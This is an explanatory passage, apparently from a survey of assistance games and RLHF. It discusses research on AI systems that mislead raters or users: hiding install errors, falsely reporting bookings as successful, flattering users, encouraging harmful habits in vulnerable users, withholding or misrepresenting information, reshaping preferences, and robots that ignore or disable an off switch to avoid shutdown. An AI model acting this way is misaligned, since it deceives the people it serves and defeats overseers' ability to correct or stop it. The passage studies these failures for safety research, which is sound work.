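People who want the tall shape now have a reason to put their block on top, since the robot is less likely to spoil the shape afterwards. A block at the side therefore indicates that the person wants the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the pragmatic robot's belief that they want the wide shape goes to 1 from any prior above zero. The belief reaches 0.55 with a rationality of 2 and 0.86 with a rationality of 5.

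This works fully in what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call *action-separable* games. In these games, each goal has best signalling actions that no other goal shares, and using them leads to a result as good as the team would get if the robot already knew the goal. They prove that one round of this reasoning then gives the best possible pair of policies, with computing time that grows only in proportion to the numbers of goals and actions. The paperclip game is not action-separable, since the person has only three moves for a continuous range of values and sometimes has to accept a slightly worse result in order to signal. When several goals share a best action, the robot learns only part of what it needs, and the paper leaves those games for future work.

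The block-building test computed the two robots' beliefs for a range of priors and levels of rationality. The literal robot's belief levelled off at its upper limit, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty. No people took part, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether real users would signal in this way.

Milli and Dragan's theorem still holds in this game. The average rewards at $b=0.25$, with perfectly rational people and robots that pick the best block for their belief, are:

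| | Person ignores the robot | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.25 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot is better on average if more than a third of people signal, but the two robots' errors affect different people. The literal robot gives the wrong shape to everyone who wants the wide one, whatever they do. The pragmatic robot places a wrong block for half of those who want the tall shape and don't signal, though they could have avoided this by starting on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac value people's ability to control the outcome, even when the robot's model of the human is inaccurate.

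A wrong prior can make the pragmatic robot do better than the literal one, even when people are literal. Suppose the robot assumes that 25% of people want the wide shape, but half of them do. If nobody signals, the literal robot now averages 1 and the pragmatic robot 1.5. The theorem doesn't apply here, because a literal robot with the wrong prior is no longer a best response to literal people. So a literal reading is safer when developers know roughly what people want but not how they behave around robots, and a pragmatic reading is safer when the prior is doubtful and people can learn which signals work.

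### The same errors in RLHF

RLHF also models the human, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and faces the same ambiguity between goals and biases. Annotators' choices would fit equally well if the sign of every score were reversed and annotators were assumed to favour the response they liked less. Developers reasonably assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, but no set of comparisons could confirm it.

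Which method is harmed more depends on the error. Misjudging how reliable people are harms RLHF less. Suppose annotators' true reliability β is 0.5 but the formula assumes 1. The fitted scores are then half their proper size, which has the same effect on the trained policy as doubling the KL coefficient λ. Developers have to tune λ anyway. In an assistance game, overestimating reliability makes the robot stop asking too early, and it may act on the wrong goal after a single observation.

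A consistent bias in people's choices is more dangerous in RLHF than in an assistance game. Suppose people choose confident answers even when those answers are no better. The reward model then overrates confidence, and training can make answers too confident for every user, just as it can make them too long. An assistant in an assistance game that doesn't account for this bias may also conclude that Alice values confidence, but the mistake concerns only Alice, and the assistant can only choose among the goals on its list. However, if developers give every copy of the assistant the same faulty human model, many users will be affected by similar mistakes.

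De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip task offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. One program asked the simulated tourist to compare pairs of trips, inferred a reward function and then planned the trip alone. Their assistant gave advice while it was still learning, and the tourist made every change. From 18 interactions onwards, the advised tourists had significantly better trips. The methods differed in how well they inferred the reward, but De Peuter and Kaski thought these differences were too small to explain the result. They attributed it more to the tourists' ability to ignore bad advice, which protects people only if they can recognise that the advice is bad.

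## People who see only part of what the assistant does

People who rate an AI system's work may also miss faults in it, because they often see less than the system does. A chatbot may read ten web pages and show its user one paragraph, or run a hundred commands and mention two. Raters can judge only the part they see, so RLHF moves the policy towards work that looks good to them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this if they leave out the same things.

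### Looking better than the truth

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this failure. Let $s$ be everything that happens in an episode, $G(s)$ its true return, and $O(s)$ what the rater sees of it. The rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened and values the episode at

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

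The apparent return of an episode, $G_{\text{obs}}$, is the average true return of the episodes that the rater thinks may have occurred. If raters choose between episodes by the Boltzmann model, using these apparent returns, then standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, instead of the true return $G$. For a policy $\pi$, $J(\pi)$ is the average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average apparent return. $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates the returns of its episodes, respectively.

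A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a higher $\bar E^+$, so it looks better and the rater overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $J$ and a lower $\bar E^-$, so it gives up real value while making the rater underestimate it less. Neither definition involves intent.

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF prefers a policy that is truly worse than the best one, that policy shows at least one of these faults relative to the best policy. The reason is that

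$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so it produces either larger overestimates or smaller underestimates.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers, for a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages, but the reward for a hidden failure is −6 because the user dislikes not being told. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

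Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. An openly logged failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 6 = −5, but the rater sees an even chance of 1 or −5, which averages −2. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent return by 2 and lowers the true return by 1. The table gives the averages for this case and for a second one, in which success is unlikely and the rater is very suspicious.

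| After installing the drivers, the agent | 50% success, 50% suspicion: true | apparent | 10% success, 90% suspicion: true | apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF picks the policy that hides errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below five sixths. This is deceptive inflation. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore picks the policy that tries an installation that will probably fail and logs the result. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time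 to discuss what to do next.

So a suspicious rater avoids one fault but may cause the other. Raters would make no error on average if they knew exactly which policy produced the log and how often installations fail, but they don't know the policy, and it changes during training.

Developers could instead correct the human model to account for what raters see and believe. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew. The learner found the best policy in three of four settings where standard RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth setting, the first case in the table, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of success with and without hidden errors from the rater's comparisons. A reward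 function that gives an enormous reward to success with hidden errors fits those comparisons equally well. With real raters, developers would also have to find out what each rater believes when they see a given log.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for the effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They gave 35 experienced readers up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience up to ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could see the passage, and the students could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

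The questions had known answers and the programs had a full set of tests, so the researchers could compare people's approval with actual correctness. After RLHF, approval rose but correctness hardly changed. The table's last two columns cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
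|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to public votes on chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent about as much time as before, or slightly more. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model, although a similar probe had spotted flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately sabotaged.

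These figures probably overstate what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens, when a typical one has about 5,000. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions. It could not learn to answer correctly, so it could improve its score only by arguing better.

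Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full passages, a newer model and reasoning written out before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward model's score rose with it. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not rerun that experiment or repeat the study with human raters.

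The original experiment shows what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the answer and the policy can't find it. The raters did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens when a model can earn the same reward by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They treat user feedback as a different case from feedback by paid annotators, and say the problem has already occurred in a product trained on user feedback.

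### Users who press thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. They started from a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

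In one environment, the user asks the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The trained chatbot learned a conversational form of deceptive inflation. It would say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had not yet tried to book, or suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another environment, users ask for support in something harmful, such as returning to drug use. These users can see the whole answer, but they rate the chatbot well if it encourages them, even though this will hurt them later.

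Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded it, which is unrealistic for the second environment. The researchers then made most users sensible and left a small minority whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour. It gave everyone else normal advice, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem.

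Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data throughout training reduced the behaviour only a little, although it improved scores on safety tests. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some environments, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. The researchers designed these simulated users to have exploitable weaknesses, so the results don't measure how common such users are, but they show that a chatbot can learn to exploit them even if they are uncommon.

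A few months later OpenAI had a similar problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

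The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, then began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. When users rated a flattering answer, they could read all of it but couldn't yet see how following it would affect them.

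OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release. Such tests would probably catch another model that flattered everyone, but they may miss one that singles out a few people. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to manipulate users often scored no worse on a standard sycophancy test than they had before training.

### Whether a shared reward removes the incentive

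In an assistance game, the assistant's return depends on the person's true goal θ, so an undeserved good rating gains it nothing. An assistant maximising the true columns in the CUDA table would log its errors in the first case and stop in the second. It may even put effort into revealing a failure.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant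 therefore turns logging on in the best pair of policies.

This argument depends on a reward computed from the true goal. Developers can compute one in a simulation, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in Minecraft, or where a task has a known answer. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

With real users, no program can look up θ, so someone has to judge whether the assistant achieved the goal. If that person can be fooled, training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ again. Calling the problem an assistance game doesn't prevent this, because Emmons and colleagues show that RLHF fits their definition of one, as a game in which the person's only move is to say which of two episodes is better.

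An assistant trained on the true goal can still misread people who see only part of what it does. Suppose Alice's robot burns the bottom of a pie. She sees only the top and says it looks perfect. If the robot models Alice as having seen the whole pie, it concludes that she likes a burnt crust. The robot has no reason to seek praise for its own sake, but it has learned the wrong goal from her praise. A correct model of Alice would include what she could see.

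### Why an optimal assistant may hide information

Even when the assistant and the person have the same reward, the assistant's best policy may involve showing the person less. Emmons and colleagues extend the assistance game so that each player has their own partial observations. They call an assistant's action *observation interference* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first alone, for instance by deleting lines from a log. They identify three reasons for interference, each with different assumptions about the person.

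An assistant may hide things because it knows something it can't say. In the paper's example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which of them work with the other software. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If only one of four available versions is compatible, someone choosing at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, but they always succeed if the assistant removes the other three. The person behaves optimally and takes the list at face value, and every best pair of policies includes this filtering.

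The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it has no private information or can freely tell the person everything. Emmons and colleagues don't think this settles the matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. They also prove that there is always a best pair of policies that avoids interference when we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. For example, a person learns more from the short list than from the full one if they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions. Without knowing this rule, the person has just seen less, and users of a language model rarely know its policy.

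An assistant may also mislead a person to find out what they want. Suppose someone has to pick one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose for them between a computer built for graphics processors (GPUs) and one built for ordinary processors (CPUs). They care a lot about that difference and a little about which company made the CPU. Both computers on offer now are CPU machines, so if the assistant describes them honestly, the person's choice reveals only their preference about the manufacturer. If it falsely presents one as a GPU machine, the choice reveals whether they prefer GPUs or CPUs, which the assistant needs to know for the later decision.

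In the paper's version, the right manufacturer is worth 1 and the right type of machine later is worth 10. If every preference is equally likely, the honest display averages 1 + 5 = 6 and the false one averages 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. This assumes a person who always takes the best option on display and never uses a choice to send a signal. If the person can tell the assistant what they prefer, both get 11 and the assistant has no reason to lie about the machines. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden.

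The last reason the assistant may withhold information is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With Boltzmann rationality and β = 1, someone who has read the manual chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1. Someone who has read the summary expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time. The average reward is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant withholds the manual.

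This last result depends heavily on the human model. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but in the calculation the person makes more mistakes only because they learn that less is at stake. At low enough values of β, the assistant in this example does better to provide the manual. Nobody has tested whether real people behave this way, and an assistant with a wrong model of their mistakes could withhold information that they would have used well.

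In a simulation in the same paper, a person chooses among five products, each with one quality that only the person can see and another that the assistant may have information about. The assistant can hide products but can't describe them. When it had no information that the person lacked, each hidden product lowered the average reward. The more information it had, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point, because the person couldn't use their own information about hidden products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice itself.

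In all these cases the assistant hides information for the person's benefit, but someone reading a shortened log can't tell whether it was shortened for that reason or to hide a failure. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could say when they have left something out and let users turn the filtering off. This would give users some protection even when the assistant's model of them is wrong.

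### Goals that the assistant can change

So far θ has been fixed, and the person has lacked information only about the world. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies problems in which the person's reward function can change over time and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. The same event may then have a different value under the person's reward function today than under the one they will have next month.

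Suppose Alice values a cherry pie at 10 and an apple pie at 4. The robot could serve apple pie every night and praise it, and after five pies she would value apple at 12. The total value of 30 pies depends on whether the robot scores them by her original tastes or her changed ones.

| Scored by | 30 cherry pies | 30 apple pies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's taste at the start | 300 | 120 |
| her taste when she eats each pie | 300 | 320 |
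| her taste at the end | 300 | 360 |

A robot that uses either of the last two rules will change her taste. She would be pleased with the result, so asking her afterwards wouldn't reveal a problem. The first rule prevents this, but it also makes the robot follow her old taste even if she comes to prefer apple for good reasons of her own. A robot that avoided every action that might change her taste could hardly cook for her.

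Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of alignment for problems where preferences can change, and show that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. They also show that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence in these problems.

In one of Williams and colleagues' experimental environments, a user asks a chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learns to play down the dangers. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic. But even if each rating is sincere and the user has seen the whole conversation, developers still have to decide whether the user's view before the first cigarette counts for more than the view afterwards.

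In RLHF, developers partly choose which preferences the assistant should serve when they decide whom to ask and when. Paid annotators, users who have just read an answer and the same users a month later may all give different ratings. In the standard assistance game, developers make this choice by assuming a single reward parameter θ that the assistant's actions can't change. If that assumption is false, they have to choose which of the person's successive reward functions the assistant should serve, and they can't determine this by observing the person's behaviour.

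## Feedback after training: new preference data, corrections and switching off

After a system's training ends, people still complain about it, correct it or turn it off. In the learn-then-optimise pipeline, developers can use these reactions only by collecting new comparisons, refitting the reward model and retraining the policy. An assistant in an assistance game treats each reaction as evidence about θ and can change its next action in response.

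### New rounds of comparisons

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. Collecting them only at the start gave poor results. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies repeated endlessly. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described updating their reward model and chatbot about once a week with new human comparisons. In a test that held the amount of data constant, people preferred the chatbot trained on data that included later rounds.

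The earlier example of three responses shows why fresh data helps. The dangerous response turns up in about one pair in 500 from the reference policy, but in almost one pair in five after training with λ = 0.5. To get 100 comparisons that include it, annotators would need to judge about 50,000 pairs from the reference policy but only about 520 from the trained one. Optimising against a flawed reward model makes the flaw much easier to find, provided that annotators recognise the danger when they see it. The corrected policy may then exploit some other error, which takes another round of feedback to find.

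The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly explains that comparing the current policy's responses can expose ranking errors that a fixed set of comparisons misses, although the new comparisons cover only what the policy produces. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that sampling from the current policy becomes crucial when the best policy is far from the reference policy in KL divergence. This agrees with the coverage bound, in which the same reward error can do more damage as the policy moves away from the data.

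Fresh data isn't always better, however. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes an experiment with two rounds of preference training, each using either the model's own responses or responses from elsewhere. Based on the results, the researchers divided training into an early stage, when outside responses work better, and a later stage, when the model's own responses do. A plausible reason is that a weak model seldom writes anything good enough to learn from.

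The main drawback of fully online methods is the labelling, since a person or a reward model must judge new responses throughout training (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025). A compromise that needs less labelling is to generate one batch of responses from the current model before training starts or resumes, and mix the resulting comparisons with older data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online training often did better than offline training, but defends work on offline methods.

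*OffSeeker* (2026) describes an offline way to train agents for long research tasks, where online reinforcement learning is expensive. The developers had a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, then paired its two best attempts with its two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. Because the pairs came from the model's own attempts, they reflected its behaviour when training began, but less so as the policy changed. The developers ranked the attempts by evaluation scores, not users' reactions, so a new round of preference data may contain nothing about what users have complained of.

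Between rounds, the policy can still adapt within a conversation. If a user says that an answer was too long, the complaint becomes part of the policy's input, and the next answer will probably be shorter. But the reward model and the policy's weights stay the same. The user has to repeat the complaint in the next conversation unless the product stores it in memory, and other users who want shorter answers have to ask for them too.

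### A correction changes the belief

Suppose Alice's robot starts with its usual belief of 50% apple, 30% blueberry and 20% cherry, and reaches for the apples while she watches. Under its human model, she says "stop" 90% of the time when the robot has the wrong fruit and 5% of the time when it has the right one. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Filling | Belief before | Chance of "stop" | Belief after "stop" | Belief after silence |
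|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 50% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Blueberry | 30% | 90% | 57% | 6% |
| Cherry | 20% | 90% | 38% | 4% |

The correction almost rules out apple but doesn't help the robot choose between the other two, whose probabilities stay in a ratio of three to two. Starting a blueberry pie is now worth 5.7 and asking is worth 9, so the robot asks. If Alice says nothing, carrying on with apple is worth 9.05, slightly more than asking. But her silence isn't evidence about which pie she wants if she has left the room, and a robot whose human model ignores that possibility will become too confident. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their Minecraft assistant also learned from corrections.

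The robot treats a correction as evidence, which stronger evidence can outweigh. In an earlier example, nine trips to the fridge left the robot 99.8% sure that Alice wanted plain cherry, when she really wanted a mixture. If she now says "stop" as it reaches for the cherries, its belief falls only to 96.5%. Carrying on is worth 9.65 and asking 9, so it carries on. If she says "stop" again, and the robot treats this as independent evidence, its belief falls to 61% and it asks.

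### The off-switch game

A robot that can disregard a correction might also prevent one. Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigible* in 2015 for an AI system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", as quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). A system with almost any fixed goal has a reason not to cooperate, since it can't achieve the goal once someone has turned it off.

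*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied whether uncertainty about the goal changes this. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, and only the person knows $U$. The robot can act without consulting the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

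Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A faultless person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than acting. The result changes when the robot is surer of itself:

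| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a faultless person | Wait for a person who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

In general, if the action is good with probability $p$ and the person errs with probability $e$, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p-e)$. Waiting is better than acting when $p<1-e$. So this robot defers as long as its confidence is lower than the person's reliability. (If $p$ is below $e$, it switches itself off.)

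For any distribution of $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is faultless, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision works like free information about the sign of $U$. A switch that went off at random, as if struck by lightning, would carry no such information, and waiting would never be better than the robot's own best choice.

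The incentive can become very small. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 1, and the person is faultless, Δ is 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.08 when it is 1 and 0.004 when it is 0.5. A small penalty for asking would then stop the robot from waiting. In the worked example with $p=0.95$, even a faultless person adds only 0.5, so the robot acts alone if it values the person's time at more than 0.5. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that minor changes to three assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction. The assumptions are that asking for feedback carries no penalty, that the person is rational and that the game is played only once.

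Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard every failure to defer as a fault. For example, they consider it irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. They also analysed the case of a noisily rational person and a normally distributed belief. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered those assumptions unrealistic and, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality. They found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

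Making the robot less sure than its evidence justifies can encourage deference, but it also makes the robot less useful. If an action is good 95% of the time and the designer makes the robot believe it is good only 60% of the time, the robot waits for the fallible person and gets 7.5 instead of 9. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

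### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

These calculations use the robot's own probabilities. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its actions are good, but only 40% of them are. It expects 9 from acting and 7.5 from waiting for the fallible person, so it acts without giving the person a chance to switch it off. Acting yields −2 on average, whereas waiting would have yielded 2, so people would want an off switch in this situation.

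*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes games in which a programming error makes a robot ignore a person's advice. In the simplest, the robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky route is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programmer has got the sign wrong, so the robot computes 2 + 52θ. It values the risky route at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. Learning that θ is 1 strengthens its preference for that route. Even if the person gives perfect advice and the other robots follow it, the average result is −1.05, because one case in twenty ends in −50.

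Carey then adds a point on the risky route where the person can tell the robot to shut down, and tries several ways to make that command work.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instruction counts as advice | ignores it | negative |
| Program forces the robot to obey the instruction | shuts down | 0.9 |
| Same, but the robot can go round the point with the button | goes round it | negative |
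| Robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as do robots without the fault | 0 |
| Shutting down pays what the robot expected from continuing, and going round costs a little | shuts down | positive |
| Same, but going round pays a little | goes round it | negative |

The last two rows show a simple version of *utility indifference*, a proposal to compensate the robot so that it neither seeks shutdown nor avoids it. This version fails if avoiding the button has even a slight advantage. The theorem about faultless people doesn't apply to any of these games, because it assumes that the robot's belief is correct.

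A more ordinary error is to leave out something people care about. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a repeated game in which a person orders one of several actions in each round and the robot may choose a different one. With the correct list of features, a robot that treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants does better than one that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's mistakes. If the list includes irrelevant extra features, the robot obeys more and still does better than one that always obeys. If features are missing, it obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the robot then goes on taking some worse actions indefinitely, even as it receives more orders.

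Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. Under a common way of estimating θ, a robot with the right features should nearly always obey the person's first order. If its estimate implies that it should disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it should simply obey from then on. They also propose a robot that obeys for a fixed period, checks how well its model predicted the orders, and continues to obey if the predictions were poor. Carey shows how this second robot can fail. If it can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label, it predicts every order correctly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action forever, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

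On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that how to address such errors depends on how well designers have identified the relevant features. If they have done this well, perhaps for a self-driving car, they should let the system weigh orders as evidence. If they haven't, they should want it to be generally obedient for a long initial period. Hadfield-Menell argued that the inference itself would produce this obedience if the robot considered a much larger set of possible rewards, because it would need far more information before it could overrule anyone. This assumes that designers know how well they have identified the features, and that the larger set contains what is missing from the smaller one.

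Carey proposed a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that overrides everything else. The rest of the system would need a slight reason to keep the module and no reason to remove it, even if the system's reward function or prior were wrong. Carey thought that an assistance game could probably describe such a system, but didn't construct one. Without an override, a correct list of goals isn't always enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed with their blocks that a literal robot with too strong a prior can leave a person no move that corrects it.

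### Fully updated deference

Even without programming errors, a robot that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once the robot has learned everything it can about the person's goal, it maximises an average over the goals it still considers possible, and so behaves like a system with a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it may have a reason to resist shutdown now.

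In the worked example, suppose the robot can disable the switch, do nothing for a week and watch the person until it knows whether the action is good. It would then act only if the action was good, which is worth 6 on average. Letting the fallible person decide now is worth 4, so the robot disables the switch. The person benefits if the robot draws the right conclusion from watching, but can no longer stop it if the conclusion is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned this possibility as a limitation at the end of their paper, because in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$.

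Stuart Russell, a co-author of that paper and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, debated the argument with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post's example is an AI that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might let people stop it while it is unsure, but once someone has told it the colour, it no longer needs their opinion.

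Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a prior probability of zero. In *Human Compatible*, he says they should never do this. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the book, the AI could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more as the simple ones fail to explain people's behaviour. Shah thought this could work in principle, but questioned whether anyone could compute it and how it would handle changing preferences.

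The reply also depends on the AI having a good model of the human. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a goal and its exact opposite can fit the same behaviour equally well when the planner, which maps goals to actions, is unknown. An AI could therefore give the true goal a positive prior and still never settle on it. Shah similarly suggested that an AI might have a reasonable prior but wrong assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences.

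Russell also replies that watching is itself an action, so before disabling anything, the AI should propose "do nothing and keep observing" and let the person refuse. It would skip this step only if it were already certain what the person would decide. Russell sees no problem if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. This argument assumes that the person never makes mistakes. With the payoffs in the worked example and a person who errs a fifth of the time, a robot that is more than 80% sure that watching is good won't ask. Yudkowsky's objection also concerns what the AI does after it has finished watching.

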